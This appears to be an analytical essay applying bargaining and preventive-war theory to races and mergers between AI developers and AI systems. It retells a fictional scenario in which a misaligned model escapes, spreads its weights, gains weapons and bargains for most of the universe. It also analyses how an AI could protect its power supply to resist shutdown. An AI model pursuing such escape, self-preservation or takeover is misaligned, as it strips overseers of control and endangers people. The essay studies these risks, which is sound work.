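A party can have a reason to attack even while its power is growing. Suppose side 1 has 60 units of power and side 2 has 40, and side 1 expects that by the merger it will have 72 and side 2 will have 80. Side 1's share would fall from 60 to about 47 per cent, which gives it a reason to attack. If both sides grew at the same rate, neither would have this reason, so some proposals for preventing a race tie the parties' growth together.

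Expected spending on grabbing also makes waiting less attractive. If side 1 would have to spend 5 before the merger just to limit its decline, waiting is worth 5 less, and a loss of 7 points is enough to make it attack. The effect is much larger in the basic contest, where two equal sides spend 25 each and are left with 25 each. If either could attack at the start with even odds, it would expect 50(1 − d), which is 40 when d is 0.2. Waiting would be better only if war destroyed more than half the prize. This comparison assumes that a side can attack with the power it already has and that d includes whatever the fighting uses up.

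In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell described the same motive among states. He pointed out that a state that can deter its rival forever may still attack if deterrence is expensive enough. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

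The value of d can differ between the parties. A war that ruined cities and farmland could destroy most of what people care about but very little of what a misaligned AI cares about. If an AI with a power of 0.4 expected war to destroy only 5 per cent of the prize's value to it, a loss of 2 percentage points would be enough for it to attack.

### Why promises do not remove the motive

In the example, side 1 can expect 48 from a war today and side 2 can expect 32, so the bargaining range for side 1's share runs from 48 to 68. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that rational states can sometimes fight even when such a range exists, either because they have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to bluff about it, or because they face a commitment problem.

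A rising party creates a commitment problem. Suppose side 1's power will fall to 0.45 before the merger, and side 2 promises to give it 50 at the merger. By then, side 1 could get only 0.45 × 80 = 36 by fighting, so side 2 could offer 40 and side 1 would have to accept. Both sides can see this in advance. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, similarly explains that a rising state would like to guarantee its restraint, but the guarantee becomes worthless once that state is dominant.

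Fearon stressed that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. This can happen when both sides judge each other's strength and motives correctly. Better intelligence might prevent a war that started from a bluff, but it could make this kind of war more likely by showing the declining side how fast it is falling behind.

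The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon concluded more cautiously that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably did not cause the war alone. They feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

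The 12-point threshold depends on how the merger divides what the parties save by not fighting. The simple condition assumes that they divide it in proportion to their power at the time. Powell's condition for a preventive war, D(1 − d) > d, gives a much higher threshold because it is based on the best offer the declining side could get without leaving the rising side less than it could win by fighting.

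| Who gets what the parties save by not fighting | What side 1 receives at the merger | Loss of power that makes side 1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| The rising side gets all of it | (p − D)(1 − d) | Any loss |
| Each side gets a part in proportion to its power | p − D | More than 12 points |
| Each side gets half | (p − D)(1 − d) + d/2 | More than 12.5 points |
| The declining side gets all of it | (p − D)(1 − d) + d | More than 25 points |

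So the terms the parties expect can double the loss a declining side will tolerate, or leave it unwilling to tolerate any, but the rising side must also accept those terms.

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power from one period to the next with the losses the parties avoid by keeping the peace, so the speed of the shift also matters. If states divide some benefits every year, a slowly rising state can compensate its rival along the way. But if a merger divides the benefits only once, the declining side gets nothing in the meantime. A loss of 3 points a year for five years then has the same effect as a loss of 15 points in one year, and in the example side 1 should attack at the start.

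### Concessions that strengthen the other side

A rising party might try to calm its rival by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon noted that great powers used to do something like this by letting rivals take compensating territory. AI developers could hand over chips, and Wei Dai's merger scheme would have both parties hand over everything. But a transfer also changes the next round of bargaining.

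In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that, on Fearon's reading, both governments had wanted to avoid.

*Bargaining Over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models bargaining in which each concession changes the two sides' chances of winning a war. Powell reports that the sides never fight as long as a small concession changes those chances only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time, each time demanding the most the other will accept without fighting. War becomes possible when one concession makes the chance of victory jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell found that if war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the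 jump must be larger than d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain. When d is 0.2, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

Chips and electricity are easy to transfer in small amounts, so bargaining over them should be relatively safe. Bargaining over a trained model or an important algorithm is riskier, because once a party hands over a copy, its rival can run it on all its own chips and nobody can take the knowledge back. A developer that could accept losing a tenth of its data centres might reasonably fight before giving up its best model.

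### The advantage of striking first

An attacker may have better odds than a defender because it can choose when to strike and disable the other side's systems before they respond. Fearon compared the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them keep the peace, because a gunslinger who trusts the other and is shot cannot retaliate.

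Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of victory by 5 points. Side 1 can then expect 0.65 × 80 = 52 from attacking, so it will attack if it expects to lose 8 points of power. If the advantage is more than 10 points, side 2, with a power of 0.4, will attack even if neither side expects to lose any power. At exactly 10 points, it can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from attacking, the same as it would get from the merger. A split of 58 to 42 would keep both sides peaceful up to an advantage of 12.5 points. Above that, no split can keep both peaceful, which is Powell's condition for this kind of war.

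Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace for years with the same weapons they used in 1914. He thought it more likely that the advantage shrinks the set of deals both sides would keep, which makes other problems harder to solve. A merger could temporarily create a first-strike advantage, because the parties would have to open their systems to inspection to check each other's power. A side that had just learned where its rival was vulnerable would have a brief chance to use the information.

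### When the hope of a deal leads to more war

A party that can see its rival building up can decide how to respond. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, studied what happens when both sides arm in secret and expect to negotiate afterwards.

In one version of the model, the sides compete for a prize of 100, and a war destroys 20. Each side secretly decides whether to arm, which reduces its payoff by 6. An armed (strong) side beats an unarmed (weak) one three times in four, and sides of equal strength have even odds. Each side then demands a share. If the demands total 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. Otherwise, they fight.

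A strong side expects 60 from fighting a weak one, so it demands 60. It expects 40 from fighting another strong one. Compared with an equal split of 50, it could gain 10 by fighting a weak side or lose 10 by fighting a strong one. Meirowitz and colleagues use the ratio of that gain to that loss, γ, to describe how tempting war is for a strong side, and here γ is (60 − 50)/(50 − 40) = 1. A weak side demands 40, since it expects only 20 from fighting a strong one. Two strong sides demand 120 between them and go to war, while all other pairs settle.

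A side that arms gains 10 if its rival is weak, because it receives 60 instead of 50. It gains nothing if the rival is strong, because fighting and conceding are both worth 40. Arming is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is weak at least 60 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, each side arms with a probability of 40 per cent, so there is a 16 per cent chance that both arm and fight.

Suppose the two sides can talk before making their demands, so they tell each other how strong they are and try to agree. Two strong sides can sometimes settle on an equal split, but if they did so too often, weak sides would pretend to be strong. At the original level of arming, two strong sides can settle one time in six, which reduces the chance of war from 16 to 13 per cent.

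The talks also make arming less risky. When two strong sides meet, each now sometimes gets 50 instead of going to war, while weak sides get no more than before. Both sides therefore arm more often, until a strong side is as likely to go to war as it was without talks. If the talks still settle one in six meetings between strong sides, each side arms 48 per cent of the time and the chance of war is 19 per cent, higher than without talks.

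A mediator can avoid this by controlling what each side learns. Each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong, and the mediator proposes a division. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator proposes 60 to 40 in the strong side's favour nine times in ten, and an equal split otherwise. When both are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split 17.5 per cent of the time and otherwise lets the talks fail. A strong side that is offered an equal split can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong, and the two are equally likely. Fighting would therefore bring it 50 on average, so it may as well accept.

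Strong sides then get exactly what they would get by fighting, and weak sides get slightly more than they would without a mediator, which makes arming less attractive.

| | Chance that each side arms (per cent) | Chance of war (per cent) | Left for both sides after arming and war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40 | 16 | 92.0 |
| Direct talks | 48 | 19 | 90.4 |
| Mediator | 36 | 11 | 93.5 |

The mediator in the model has no secret information and no power to enforce anything. Its only aim is to settle the current dispute, but Meirowitz and colleagues proved that a mediator who set out to discourage arming could do no better without money to reward or punish the sides. The mediator must be able to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, because otherwise weak sides would lie. The results also require a moderate cost of arming, between 5 and about 6.7 in this example.

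### What this implies for a merger

In this model, the risk of war discourages arming, and a credible prospect of merging reduces that risk. In the same example, suppose that a strong side and a weak one always inspect each other's power and then merge on a 60-40 split, while two equal sides merge on a 50-50 split. Mergers between two strong sides sometimes fail, for instance because neither can verify what the other has hidden, and the two sides then fight.

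| Chance that two strong sides manage to merge (per cent) | Chance that each side arms (per cent) | Chance of war (per cent) | Left for both sides after arming and war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 16 | 92.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 90.0 |
| 40 | 67 | 27 | 86.7 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 80.0 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 84.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 88.0 |

As the merger becomes more reliable, war at first becomes more likely, because each side is more likely to arm. Greater reliability reduces the danger only once both sides are certain to arm. Even a merger that never fails leaves the two sides with less than they had when no merger was possible, because both always arm. The figures are specific to this example, but they suggest that a merger is most dangerous when both sides consider it likely but not certain.

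This seems to conflict with the basic contest model, where sides arm as much for a merger as for a war. But in that model, a side's losses from fighting are the same however much it has armed. Here, arming can lead to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

Making arms visible would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) assumed that countries see each other's arms before deciding whether to fight. When a binding settlement becomes more likely in their model, peace becomes more common overall, but countries' arms levels spread further apart and war becomes more likely when they cannot negotiate. The countries can also end up worse off, because they arm to improve their bargaining positions. Jackson and Morelli found matching trends in data on wars from 1816 to 2000, although many other things changed over those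 years.

Making war less destructive can also make it more likely. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022), in *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, found this effect for outside interventions that reduce the damage of war indiscriminately. The preventive-attack condition implies something similar. If better backups and dispersed data centres cut d from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss that would lead a party with a power of 0.6 to attack falls from 12 points to 6.

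### A fictional race that ends in a bargain

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario shows how these motives might combine, from a race through an attack to a final division. AI forecasters wrote it, but it is fiction, so its events are not evidence.

In the story, the misaligned model Agent-4 expects its developer, OpenBrain, to discover its goals. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the copy joins forces with the leading Chinese model, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger. In the United States, OpenBrain's two closest rivals merge, and the smaller firm's owners get 40 per cent of the shares. The US president then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and sell most of its computing power to the merged company, whose model, Elara-3, is aligned.

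Agent-4 has escaped by then. It could try to take over the world or negotiate with humans for a share of future resources, and it chooses a plan that helps with both. It publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it. This gives it computing power, access to weapons, and stronger threats to make if it has to bargain.

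Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, estimate they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because the United States has more computing power. They decide to act while they still have an advantage, as the preventive-attack condition predicts for a party in steep decline. In December, Iran sends a drone swarm to strike one of the merged company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and calls the attack a defence against American AI progress. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if that progress continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

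The two misaligned AIs conclude that they probably cannot start the world war they would need, so they contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 gets 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

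The weaker parties therefore end up with three-quarters of the prize. If humans had a 90 per cent chance of winning and cared only about the expected amount, a 25 per cent share would be better than fighting only if the war destroyed more than 72 per cent of what they valued. In the scenario, this split happens because Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and, like the people it represents, would accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing everything. So the split in the scenario depends on how much harm each side can do and is willing to risk, as well as on who would probably win.

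The AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the special chips it needs take almost a year to make. Until those chips are ready, governments keep about 90 per cent of AI computing power shut down under a public arms-control treaty. Most of these governments do not know that Consensus-1 will also enforce the AIs' division of space. Consensus-1 reflects Dai's idea that two AIs could trust a successor they had built together, but the dangerous period lasts until there is enough hardware to run it.

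Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that events in the story moved a bit too fast and ended a bit too well, although similar things often happened in the group's tabletop exercises. A note to the scenario says that the deal could also have collapsed into a world war, and that a version in which it held was easier to model.

### Sabotage as deterrence

The drone strike in the scenario is an attempt to slow a rival down without conquering it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that threats of this kind could keep the peace between states. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Expecting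 this should deter every state from trying. The paper also recommends that states agree on how such a conflict would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let each other see more of what happens inside them.

Sabotage reduces D in the attack condition. Suppose side 1 expects to lose 15 points before the merger, which makes waiting worth 45, while attacking is worth 48. If it can use 2 points on sabotage that limits the loss to 5, it keeps 53 and no longer has a reason to attack. The threat of sabotage alone may be enough, since a rival that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. In a related argument about states, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro wrote in 2014 that a state can deter a rival from investing in a large gain in power by threatening war, if it can see the investment. They therefore expected preventive wars mainly where such investments are hard to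 see.

Sabotage still carries a high risk of war. If it had a one-in-three chance of starting one, side 1 would expect (2/3) × 53 + (1/3) × 46, or about 51, which is more than 48, so side 1 would accept the risk. Its rival might also be unable to tell whether an intrusion was meant to slow one project or to prepare for a full attack, and might strike first to be safe.

An expected merger strengthens the incentive to sabotage, because sabotage raises the saboteur's share even if neither side seeks dominance. Suppose side 1's share of power is steady at 60 per cent, and spending 2 on sabotage would raise it to 65. The sabotage would benefit side 1 if the chance of starting a war were below about 18 per cent. Side 1 could describe this grab as deterrence. Sabotage is less useful against hidden progress, such as a more efficient algorithm running on ordinary servers.

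*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, is more pessimistic about the period before one state builds superintelligence. It applies Fearon's two causes of war and concludes that both, but especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war. Both views assume that states will act if a rival is taking a decisive lead, but they differ on whether states can stop at limited sabotage.

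### Signs that a race is becoming a conflict

An outside observer cannot see p, D and d directly, but can watch for conduct that changes them. Each kind of such conduct also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it makes an attack more likely | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A party's own forecasts show its share falling fast, or its officials talk about a closing window | The expected loss D is rising | It is lobbying for a larger budget |
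| A party switches from building its own capacity to stealing models, blocking chip supplies or damaging data centres | It raises its share faster by weakening its rival, and the rival's D rises | Ordinary espionage or trade policy |
| A party moves computing power underground, spreads it across countries or stockpiles chips | War would destroy less of what it values, so d is lower | Protection from accidents or cheaper electricity |
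| A party plants hidden access in its rival's networks or military systems | Striking first becomes more effective | Intelligence gathering |
| A party bans inspectors or stops publishing test results | Hidden arming becomes easier, and rivals assume the worst | Protection of trade secrets |
| An AI system spreads to many governments or gains control of weapons | It has more to threaten with, and shutting it down is harder | Customers want a useful product |
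| The date of a planned merger slips, or the talks stall | The losing side faces a longer decline and more spending | The technical work is difficult |

A rising party that hardens its data centres may be protecting itself until the merger, since it gains by waiting, but a declining party that does so may be preparing to attack. If side 1 expects to lose 8 points and the threshold for attacking is a loss of 12, it should wait. Once it has dispersed its data centres enough to halve that threshold to 6, it has a reason to attack, even though its rival is growing no faster than before.

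## Choosing a division rule that rewards grabbing less

The parties race to grab resources, and have a motive to attack each other, because they expect to split the prize by power. A division rule turns their positions at the time of the merger into shares. If they expected a different rule, they could have much less reason to grab resources.

### Splitting only part of the prize by power

Suppose the parties split a fraction L of the prize by power and divide the rest in fixed shares that nothing they do can change. If the fixed shares are equal, side 1's payoff is

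(1 − L) × V/2 + L × V × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1.

The first term does not depend on x1, so side 1 behaves as if it were competing for a prize of L × V. In the basic contest, two equal sides each spend a quarter of the prize, so here each spends L × 25.

| Fraction split by power (L) | Each side spends | Each side keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

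The fixed shares can also be unequal, which helps when one side would do well in a race. If side 2 must spend three times as much as side 1 to gain the same power, a full race leaves side 1 with 56.25 and side 2 with 6.25. With L = 0.2 and equal fixed shares, side 1 would keep only 51.25, so it would prefer the race. With a 60 to 40 split of the fixed part, side 1 keeps 59.25 and side 2 keeps 33.25, so both do better than in the race.

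A low L also weakens the motive to attack. In the earlier example, a side whose power would fall from 0.6 to 0.45 before the merger did better by attacking, because it could expect 48 from war and only 45 from waiting. With L = 0.2 and equal fixed shares, it could expect 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 45 = 49 from waiting, so it would wait.

### The least that a party will accept

No party will accept less than it expects to get by fighting. Suppose side 1 has 70 per cent of the power, side 2 has 30 per cent, and war would destroy 20 per cent of a prize worth 100. Side 1 expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 from fighting, and side 2 expects 0.3 × 80 = 24. Side 1's share must therefore lie between 56 and 76, which rules out an equal split. If a mixed rule divides a fraction L of the prize by power and the rest equally, side 1 gets 50 + 20L, so L must be at least 0.3.

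The range of splits that both sides would prefer to war is as wide as the share of the prize that war would destroy. With power divided 70 to 30, side 1 would accept an equal split if war would destroy at least about 29 per cent of the prize.

Grabbing also changes the parties' fallback payoffs, which limits how low L can go even between equals. Suppose war destroys 20 per cent and the parties have chosen L = 0.1, so that each should spend 2.5 and keep 47.5. If side 1 spent 11.6 instead, it would have 82 per cent of the power and could expect 66 from a war, so it would refuse to merge for less. It would keep about 54 after its spending, which is more than 47.5, so the rule would collapse.

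At L = 0.2, each side spends 5 and keeps 45. A side that cheats does best by spending 15, which gives it 75 per cent of the power and a fallback payoff of 60. Subtracting the 15 it spent leaves 45, so it gains nothing by cheating. In general, if war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the lowest L that two equal sides can sustain is 1 − 2√(d(1 − d)).

| War destroys (per cent) | Range for side 1's share when power is 70 to 30 | Lowest L that two equal sides can sustain | Each of the equal sides spends |
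|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5 to 71.5 | 0.56 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 63 to 73 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 20 | 56 to 76 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 30 | 49 to 79 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 35 to 85 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are for the case where a side that cheats gets only the least it would accept. If cheating led the parties to abandon the rule and split everything by power, a cheater would gain more and L would have to be higher. The figures also come from the ratio version of the contest, in which a small force is enough to dominate an undefended rival.

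If AI systems could fight without doing much damage to what they value, any mixed division rule they would keep will leave a large part of the race to grab resources in place.

### Three rules from bargaining theory

Anbarci and colleagues compared division rules that give different weight to what each side could get by fighting. In their model, two parties each have some labour and some secure land, and both claim a further piece of land. Each party first decides, irreversibly, how much labour to turn into arms and how much to keep for production. The parties then divide the disputed land by a rule they both expected from the start. If they don't agree, they fight, and the winner takes all the disputed land.

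War destroys nothing in this model. The parties still gain from a deal because each extra piece of land adds less to output than the one before, so getting half for sure is worth more than a 50% chance of getting everything.

Let F be a side's fallback payoff, P its payoff under the rule, and B its best possible payoff, which it would get if the other side received just enough to agree.

| Rule | What it makes equal | Formula |
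|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | Each side's gain over its fallback payoff | P1 − F1 = P2 − F2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, after the game theorists who proposed it | The fraction of its largest possible gain that each side gets | (P1 − F1)/(B1 − F1) = (P2 − F2)/(B2 − F2) |
| Equal sacrifice | The amount by which each side falls short of its best possible payoff | B1 − P1 = B2 − P2 |

If every unit of the prize is worth the same to a side, all three rules give the same result. With power at 70 to 30 and war destroying 20 per cent, each rule gives 66 units to side 1. This is the same as a mixed rule with L = 0.8, under which two equal sides would each spend 20.

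The rules give different splits when each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose each side's payoff is the square root of its share, so that all 100 units are worth 10 and half of them are worth about 7.1. Suppose also that war destroys nothing and the winner takes everything. With power at 70 to 30, side 1's fallback payoff is 7 and side 2's is 3. Side 1 would accept any share above 49, because the square root of 49 is 7, and side 2 would accept any share above 9. Side 1's best possible payoff is therefore √91, or about 9.5, and side 2's is √51, or about 7.1.

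The last column of the next table shows what two equally placed sides would spend, assuming that spending one unit hurts a side as much as losing one unit from a share of 50.

| Rule | Side 1's share when power is 70 to 30 | Each side spends when the sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 77.1 | 35.4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 71.3 | 26.9 |
| Shares equal to power | 70 | 25 |
| Equal sacrifice | 66.7 | 20.4 |

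Anbarci and colleagues proved that this order holds for any two identical parties in their model, not only for square roots. The parties arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai-Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Since identical parties each end up with half the land under every rule, they are better off under a rule that leads them to arm less.

The proof compares how one more weapon changes a side's share under each rule. Under split-the-surplus, a weapon raises the side's fallback payoff, and the full increase is added to its share. The weapon also shrinks the total surplus, but the other side bears half of that loss. In the square-root example, equal sides arm as much under this rule as they would if they expected to fight.

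Under equal sacrifice, a side's own fallback payoff doesn't enter the formula. A weapon helps a side only by raising the share it needs before it will accept the merger, which lowers the best payoff its rival could get. But the rival's share in that best case is very large, so losing a few more units would barely reduce its payoff. The weapon therefore changes the division only a little.

The parties in the model have no contract limiting their arms, and they arm less only because they expect the rule to reward arms less. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that norms against making threats could work this way between countries, and that diplomats who call threats inappropriate help keep such norms visible. Their paper opens with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces the threat or use of force.

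The result is less reliable when the parties differ. Equal parties each get half under every rule, but the stronger side's share depends on the rule, so it compares what it would save on arms with what it would lose in its share. In the square-root example, a side with 70 per cent of the power gets about 10 units less under equal sacrifice than under split-the-surplus. Anbarci and colleagues could not solve the unequal case with algebra, so they explored it numerically. Equal sacrifice stayed best for both parties unless the differences between them were substantial. When they were, sometimes no rule was best for both, but neither of the other two rules ever was.

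The best rule also depends on how much is in dispute. With a large disputed prize, equal sacrifice did best even for somewhat unequal parties, but with a small one there might be no best rule. This is mildly encouraging for a merger, where almost everything would be in dispute. But an aligned AI with a few months' lead and a misaligned AI with much lower costs may well be too unequal for this result to hold.

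### When the parties need each other

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) asked in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* whether better rules could eliminate arming. In their working paper, two countries put part of their resources into arms and then divide the rest. Each country makes a product the other cannot, and both are better off using the two products together. War ends trade, and the winner takes all the remaining resources.

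How much each rule reduces arming depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose each country in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model starts with 50 units, and that half the resources with trade are worth exactly as much as all of them without it. If the countries expected war, each would put 25 units into arms. Under Nash's bargaining rule each would put in 10, and under equal sacrifice neither would arm. Split-the-surplus has two stable outcomes, one where each country puts 16.7 units into arms and one where neither arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect countries that can talk to settle on not arming, because both do better that way.

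Equal sacrifice can support unarmed peace because a country that values trade this much does not want to own all the resources. Its ideal division leaves its partner enough to produce goods worth buying. The partner's arms do not affect that ideal, and the rule uses only the ideal payoffs, so arming gets neither country a larger share. Nash's rule always takes the fallback payoffs into account, so both countries still arm somewhat, however large the gains from trade.

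If trade is worth less, the countries arm under every rule. When half the resources with trade are worth only 71 per cent as much as all of them without it, each country puts 20.7 units into arms under split-the-surplus, 18.3 under Nash's rule, and a smaller amount, though not zero, under equal sacrifice. If trade is worth a great deal more, the unarmed outcome disappears under split-the-surplus, because a country benefits from arming again: a few weapons would get it a larger share while still leaving its unarmed partner enough to trade with. The unarmed outcome survives under equal sacrifice.

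The condition may be hard to meet in a merger between AI systems. Humans and an AI might need each other at first, for instance if the AI depended on people to build and repair its hardware. Once an AI could do this work itself, it would gain little from cooperating. Two AI systems could also copy each other's skills, which countries with different products cannot easily do.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that war never breaks out in their model when the countries divide the resources only once, as the parties to a merger would. They warn that this may not hold if the countries have to negotiate again later. The winner of a war might never need to arm again, which could be worth more than peace with a rival it has to keep bargaining with.

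### Whether AI systems would agree on what is fair

A party that expects to be strong will prefer a rule that rewards strength, while one that expects to be weak will prefer equal sacrifice or an equal split, and each can call its preferred rule fair. A party that does not yet know whether it will be strong or weak has less reason to object to a rule that does not reward strength, so such a rule is easier to agree on early.

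Sincere disagreement about which rule is fair could do as much damage. Suppose one developer trains its system to treat split-the-surplus as fair, and another trains its system to treat equal sacrifice as fair. In the square-root example, the stronger system would ask for 77.1 units and the weaker one for 33.3. Their claims would add up to 110.4 units when only 100 are available, even though either rule would work if both systems followed it.

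*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) tested this with small learning agents. In one game, two players had to choose the same option to earn anything, and one option gave the higher total while the other was more equal. In another, players moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the highest total by always picking up certain coins together, but this benefited one player more, so an agent that favored equality would have the player who benefited less sometimes collect a coin alone.

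Agents that had trained separately but with the same idea of fairness cooperated almost as well as agents that had trained together. Agents with different ideas of fairness did much worse. In the coin game, some of them also mistook the other player's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

The experiment's remedy was to give each agent a list of acceptable norms. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different norm, it picked again from its list, and it punished only real cheating. Cooperation then failed only when the two lists had no norm in common. But flexibility was a disadvantage, because an agent that would accept either of two norms always ended up with the one its partner insisted on. These agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, whereas rivals approaching a merger would not.

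A party can protect itself by refusing unfair demands often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Suppose again that power is split 70 to 30 and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, and that side 2 thinks a fair share for side 1 is 60. If side 1 demands 66, side 2 can accept 40 per cent of the time and otherwise fight. Side 1 then expects 0.4 × 66 + 0.6 × 56 = 60, the same as if it had demanded its fair share. Side 2 would need to refuse a demand of 61 only 20 per cent of the time. This deters a greedy rival, but if the rival demands 66 because it sincerely thinks that is fair, there is a 60 per cent chance of war. Side 2 also has to be able to commit to refusing, since it would always do better by accepting 34 units than by fighting for 24.

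Today's language models have uneven leanings about fairness. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over shared resources when their needs differed. Both agents asked for the same amount in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a worse outcome than the pair could have reached. Equal requests made up 15.9 per cent of rounds for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 10.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The agents seemed to use an equal split as a shortcut instead of finding out what the other needed. This is a weak basis for expecting them to keep to a norm when much more is at stake. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents acting as buyers and sellers reached agreements easily but often failed to split the gains evenly.

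Models also bargain differently from people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared three kinds of player in the same trading game. People made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and programs that calculated the best move under uncertainty pressed for as much as possible and often refused offers. Total gains could be similar even when the players' behaviour was very different, so a developer could not tell from good overall results which norm its system was following.

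Training can move these leanings in either direction. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 models before and after the final training that makes them helpful and acceptable to users. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the earlier versions predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues think the final training pushes models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from how people actually bargain. But they tested how well the models predict people's choices, not how the models themselves would divide a prize.

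Other training works against even splits. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models learned to be fair from their general training text, with no guarantee that they would stay fair. In one negotiation game, further training to win as much as possible destroyed the models' tendency to divide things evenly. A developer preparing its system for a power-based merger would have a reason to use this kind of training, and its rivals could not easily check whether it had.

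Developers also can't count on greater intelligence to prevent incompatible demands. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that AI systems can gain other abilities without becoming skilled at bargaining, so early human-level systems might still make such demands in negotiations where failure could mean war. Two developers could lower that risk by training their systems to accept at least one division rule in common, even if they disagree about which rule is fairest.

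## Agreeing on shares early and making the agreement hold

Even a good division rule leaves the parties some reason to grab resources if it depends on their positions on the day of the merger. An early share agreement, which fixes the shares or the formula for them before power has shifted, could remove more of that reason. Some people who write about AI even expect sufficiently rational AI systems to merge as soon as they meet, so that no race ever starts.

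### The case for merging at once

If two AIs can both predict how a race between them would end, they can agree on shares that reflect the result and save the resources the race would use up. In the earlier example, side 2 needs three times as many resources as side 1 to gain the same power. A race would leave them with 56.25 and 6.25 and use up the other 37.5. If they merged at once and divided that saving equally, side 1 would get 75 and side 2 would get 25. These are the shares they would have won by racing, before subtracting what each used up.

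The parties can account for the threat of war the same way. If one AI could ruin half of what the other valued, the successor would give the first AI's goals more weight, and the first AI would never have to carry out the threat.

Splitting the savings from avoiding a fight rewards building threats. Suppose humans could certainly shut down a misaligned AI, but doing so would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources at stake. Humans would keep 80 by fighting, so if the two sides avoid the fight and split the 20 units saved equally, the AI gets 10. If the AI first protects its power supply so well that a shutdown would destroy 40, it gets 20, so each extra unit of damage it can do gains it half a unit.

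Defenders of the argument answer that the AI doesn't need to build the defences, because the negotiators can account for what it could have built. This works quite well in the basic contest. A side that spends 10 on power before the two meet can get 55 instead of 50, since it would have less left to spend if the talks failed. It has spent 10 to gain 5, so grabbing early is a mistake.

However, a side can also raise its share by making power easier to build. If it halves its cost per unit, its share rises from 50 to 66.7, so it would spend up to 16.7 before the meeting on halving it, for example through a better chip design. If both sides do this, each is back at 50, and together they have used up as much as a third of the prize.

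The race could get worse if the negotiators forecast by extending recent trends. Say both sides had 10 units of compute a year ago, and now side 1 has 20 and side 2 has 18. A split by present compute gives side 1 about 53 per cent. If the negotiators assume that both sides will keep growing at last year's rates for five more years, side 1 gets 65 per cent. Its two extra units have raised its share by 15 points over an equal split, so each side would have a strong reason to buy as many chips as it could in the year used to measure growth.

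### What an immediate merger needs

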